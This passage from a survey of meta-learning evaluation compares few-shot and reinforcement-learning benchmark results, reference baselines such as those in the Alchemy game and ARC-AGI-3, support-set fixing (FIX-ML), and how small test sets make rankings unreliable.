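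| Method | Classes, familiar | Classes, unfamiliar | Outlines, familiar | Outlines, unfamiliar | Body parts, familiar | Body parts, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 70.4 | 59.4 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| MAML | 58.7 | 61.6 | 54.7 | 42.1 | 25.4 | 33.0 |
| Fine-tuning, head started from class averages | 50.8 | 50.7 | 60.0 | 43.4 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| New linear head on fixed features | 48.6 | 53.4 | 34.0 | 22.7 | 22.1 | 26.9 |
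| Training on the support set alone | 31.5 | 42.0 | 42.8 | 37.6 | 21.0 | 26.0 |

Earlier training matters a great deal for familiar classification but much less for body parts. In familiar classification, a network trained on the support set alone achieves only 0.23 of Prototypical Networks' above-chance score.

Prototypical Networks had the best average rank of the nine methods, although they never change their features on a new task. The benchmark therefore rewards good use of the support set, but the results don't yet show that new features are necessary. The benchmark also lacks a baseline that uses no labels.

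Meta-learning clearly beat transfer from ordinary training here, the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found on miniImageNet, possibly in part because the networks were fine-tuned for only 20 steps per task. Bohdal and colleagues also tried starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, but only with two meta-learning methods, and they kept the settings they had chosen without pretraining. With pretraining, accuracy on familiar classification fell from 66.0% to 63.5% for Prototypical Networks and rose from 58.5% to 63.9% for ProtoMAML. The experiment doesn't show how well ordinary fine-tuning would have done from the same start.

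Training on all three kinds of task together usually lowered scores. For example, Prototypical Networks' score for familiar outlines dropped from 75.8 to 63.3. On the held-out prediction tasks, MAML had the best average rank and training from random weights had the worst. But several results were no better than always predicting the average answer. Rankings alone don't show this, so a benchmark with numerical answers needs to include that constant prediction as a baseline.

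### References for reinforcement learning

Random actions are usually too weak a baseline for a reinforcement learning benchmark, because an agent may do well on a new task with skills it already has, as Mandi and colleagues' agent did when it first had to push a button. Better references are a policy without memory, which can't use what happened earlier in the task, and a policy that is told which task it faces.

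If a policy that knows the task scores about the same as one that neither knows it nor adapts, the benchmark can't test whether an agent infers the task usefully. If the policy that knows the task also fails, the problem is a lack of skill, and a meta-learning agent's low score is little evidence about its ability to adapt. When the two policies' scores are far apart, an agent's position between them shows how much it gained from its own experience. Papers should also report scores for each episode, since an average can't distinguish an agent that started well from one that improved.

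*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) is a game with such references. The player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron for points. A marker on each stone shows its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The potions' effects follow hidden rules, called a chemistry, that stay the same for ten trials and then change. Each trial has three new stones and twelve new potions. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, but all of them share some principles, such as that red and green potions always have opposite effects.

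An agent can learn the shared principles over many games and use them to work out each new chemistry quickly. Wang and colleagues trained two strong agents, IMPALA and V-MPO, then fixed their weights and tested them over 1,000 games.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| IMPALA | 140.2 |
| Random potions until a stone is worth 15, with no memory | 145.7 |
| V-MPO, text-like version without 3D graphics | 155.4 |
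| V-MPO | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer, which infers the chemistry by Bayes' rule | 284.4 |
| Player told the chemistry | 288.5 |

V-MPO closes only 7% of the score gap between the player without memory and the player that knows the chemistry ($(156.2-145.7)/(288.5-145.7)$). The ideal observer closes 97%, so a good player loses few points by having to find out the rules by experiment.

V-MPO's use of potions points to the same failure. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the last trial than in the first, because by then it had identified their effects. V-MPO's potion use did not fall. Its actions had revealed enough to identify the chemistry, but it did not use that information.

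To find out why V-MPO fell short of the ideal observer, Wang and colleagues trained another V-MPO agent that received the chemistry as an input. In the version of the game without graphics, this agent scored close to the ideal observer, so the original agent's problem was inferring the chemistry, not planning. They also trained agents with the additional task of predicting features of the game. These agents came close to the ideal observer without any extra information at test time. This kind of agent can therefore solve the game, but training for reward alone did not teach it to infer the chemistry.

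### Language models in Alchemy and in newer games

In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) gave language models a text version of the game without training them on it. They measured the average score and, separately, improvement within a game, defined as the average of the last five trials minus the first.

Given only the history of the game, Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini beat the player without memory, while Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o did not. None of them improved significantly between trials, in Gemini's case partly because it did well from the first trial. A flat curve can therefore mean either fast learning or none, and telling which requires looking at how high the scores are.

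When Sawyer and colleagues had the models stop after every trial to summarise their observations, all except o4-mini improved significantly. The summaries added no information to the history, so these models already had the information they needed but had not been using it.

A harder test changed the chemistry halfway through without warning. With summaries and some hints about the game, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered fully. GPT-4o, which had improved before the change, fell to the level of the player without memory. A model that learns one set of rules therefore may not adapt when they stop applying. Each condition had only ten games, so the study could easily have missed small improvements. These models are also now well behind the best.

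ARC-AGI-3 tests similar abilities in games with no stated rules or goal. Its score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number needed by people new to the game, so an agent that learns slowly loses points even if it finishes (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best verified model scored 0.51% on the semi-private games. By July the figure was 7.78%, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in the standard setup.

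The software around a model also has a large effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself. With the same weights, it scored 95.35% in Zeng and colleagues' system, which has the model write each game's rules as a program and check them against what has happened. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because when a game scored below 80, the system replayed it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, but this can explain only part of the 82-point gap.

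ARC Prize found with GPT-6 Astra that memory alone also affects the score, so an ARC-AGI-3 score describes a model together with its setup. Smaller systems can do well too. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with a score of 72.56%, using a solution that runs offline.

### Rankings that depend on the test tasks

A benchmark can require adaptation and still rank methods misleadingly. In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) distinguish the goal of doing well on new tasks from the training distribution, as when a phone keyboard adapts to new users, from that of doing well on tasks from a different distribution, as when a system has to learn new kinds of object.

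Theories of meta-learning usually assume that training and test tasks come from the same distribution, while miniImageNet and similar benchmarks test generalization to a different distribution. Thousands of miniImageNet training tasks draw on the same 64 classes, and no test task contains any of them. This split would be very unlikely if all the tasks came from a single distribution.

For the first goal, Setlur and colleagues used handwriting from about 3,500 people, with each writer as one task, and photographs of shoes. In a shoe task, the system sees five examples that have both attributes a customer wants and five that don't have both, and must work out what the two attributes are. The table compares accuracies in percent. MetaOptNet appears twice because it can fit its head in two ways.

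| Method | New writers | Shoes, 1,000 training tasks | Shoes, 50 training tasks | Shoes, new attributes | miniImageNet, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 94.7 | 86.6 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| MetaOptNet, ridge regression | 94.7 | 85.6 | 74.8 | 73.5 | 77.2 |
| MetaOptNet, support vector machine | 94.2 | 85.1 | 74.1 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| First-order MAML | – | 80.1 | 69.9 | 68.1 | 76.0 |

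The top three methods on miniImageNet rank in the opposite order on the writer and shoe tasks. The order on the shoe tasks stays the same when the attributes are new, so whether the tasks are familiar can't be the only cause of the reversal, and the kind of task seems to matter too.

A comparison within one dataset removes that doubt. Setlur and colleagues tested networks on new photographs of miniImageNet's training classes as well as on its new classes, and the rankings again changed. An ordinary classifier and *Meta-Baseline* beat all four meta-learning methods on the new classes, but the best meta-learning method beat both on the training classes. Plain classifiers' success on few-shot benchmarks is therefore evidence about learning unfamiliar classes, and it may not carry over to a service that adapts to new users.

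Reinforcement learning has a similar divide. Grigsby and colleagues report that MetaBFM was nearly perfect on six Meta-World tests that change only the positions in one task, but failed on the benchmark's five unseen task families. McLean and colleagues recommend building benchmarks that fall between these two kinds of test.

### Training with the same few examples every time

One training method shows how much the choice of goal matters. In standard meta-training, every small task draws fresh support images. Setlur, Li and Smith (2020), in *Is Support Set Diversity Necessary for Meta-Learning?*, picked a few images of each class before training and used only those as support images. Query images still came from the whole training set. With $S^C$ for the fixed images of the classes $C$ in a task, $Q$ for the query set and $w$ for the network's weights, their method, FIX-ML, minimises

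$$\min_w\ \mathbb E_C\,\mathbb E_{Q\mid C}\ \ell(w;\,S^C,\,Q)$$

For 5-shot miniImageNet, this means 320 support images instead of 38,400. Accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons with a 12-layer network, across three datasets and three meta-learning methods, even though having fewer distinct tasks should make it harder to learn how to learn. Most gains were below one percentage point. The largest was for Prototypical Networks on miniImageNet, where accuracy rose from 76.3% to 78.2%.

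The effect of fixing the support images depended on the size of the network. On 5-shot miniImageNet, it raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.3% with a 12-layer network and from 74.9% to 76.3% with a wider one, but lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 67.3% with a four-layer network.

The choice of fixed images mattered little. In five runs on CIFAR-FS, each with different fixed images, results varied no more than with standard training. On the training classes, the networks also learned to handle support images outside the fixed set, though not as well as networks from standard training. They did better than those networks only on new classes. Setlur and colleagues tested several explanations for this advantage and found that none fully accounts for it.

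Other groups found much the same. *Data Augmentation for Meta-Learning* (2020) reports that replacing the five fixed images per class with fixed random noise lowered accuracy only slightly, while limiting the query images lowered it more. *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (2022) found that repeating a small selection of tasks worked about as well as drawing new ones.

This may be because fixed support images make meta-training similar to ordinary classification. If the frog class always has the same five support images, the average of their embeddings acts like the weight vector for frogs in a classifier's head, and the network mainly has to embed other frog images near it. This explanation would fit the success of plain classifiers on the same benchmarks, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

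Setlur and colleagues (2021) found that FIX-ML lowers accuracy on new photographs of the training classes, so whether it is an improvement depends on which tasks the system will be used for. The same is true of training Prototypical Networks on tasks with more classes, a common way to raise their few-shot scores.

### How large a difference has to be

Many published improvements are around one percentage point, and standard benchmarks often can't measure such a small difference reliably. miniImageNet, for example, has only 20 test classes. Setlur and colleagues took two trained networks whose accuracies differed by half a point across 120 other ImageNet classes, then tested both on 100 random selections of 20 classes. In 15 of the 100, the worse network scored higher. In another 25, the better network's lead was more than twice its true size.

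Testing on more tasks doesn't solve this problem, because the tasks still use the same 20 classes. More classes do help. In a similar experiment with 160 test classes, the worse network never won. Training on more classes also made reversals less common. FIX-ML's gains are mostly small enough that this problem could affect them. The gains are consistent across twelve comparisons, which counts in FIX-ML's favour, although many of the comparisons share the same test classes.

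Choosing which version of a network to test also adds uncertainty. Researchers save a network at many points in training and usually pick the version that does best on the validation classes, which differ from the test classes. On one benchmark made from CIFAR-100, the version picked this way scored 0.7 to 1.2 points lower than the best saved version. Picking the version that does best on new images of the training classes worked well on tieredImageNet but badly on CIFAR-FS, so no rule is safe in general. At the least, every method in a comparison should use the same rule.

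Methods should also use the same network, training data and amount of tuning. Bohdal and colleagues made tuning part of their benchmark. For each method, they sampled 30 combinations of settings, trained each one briefly and kept the one with the best average result across all the validation datasets. FewTrans averages over a range of settings instead of choosing one. Equal tuning can still favour a method that works with almost any settings, but users would benefit from that too.

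Hoppmann and Scholz complain that reinforcement learning papers use different performance measures and often don't define them clearly. To compare methods fairly, researchers need to report how much experience the agent gets on a new task, whether rewards from that period count towards its score, whether it has already trained on the test tasks, and which version of the benchmark they used.

McLean and colleagues advise researchers to rerun older methods instead of copying their scores. When they ran MOORE and Soft Modularization with the same newer rewards on Meta-World's 50-task test, MOORE's published lead of almost 12 points disappeared.
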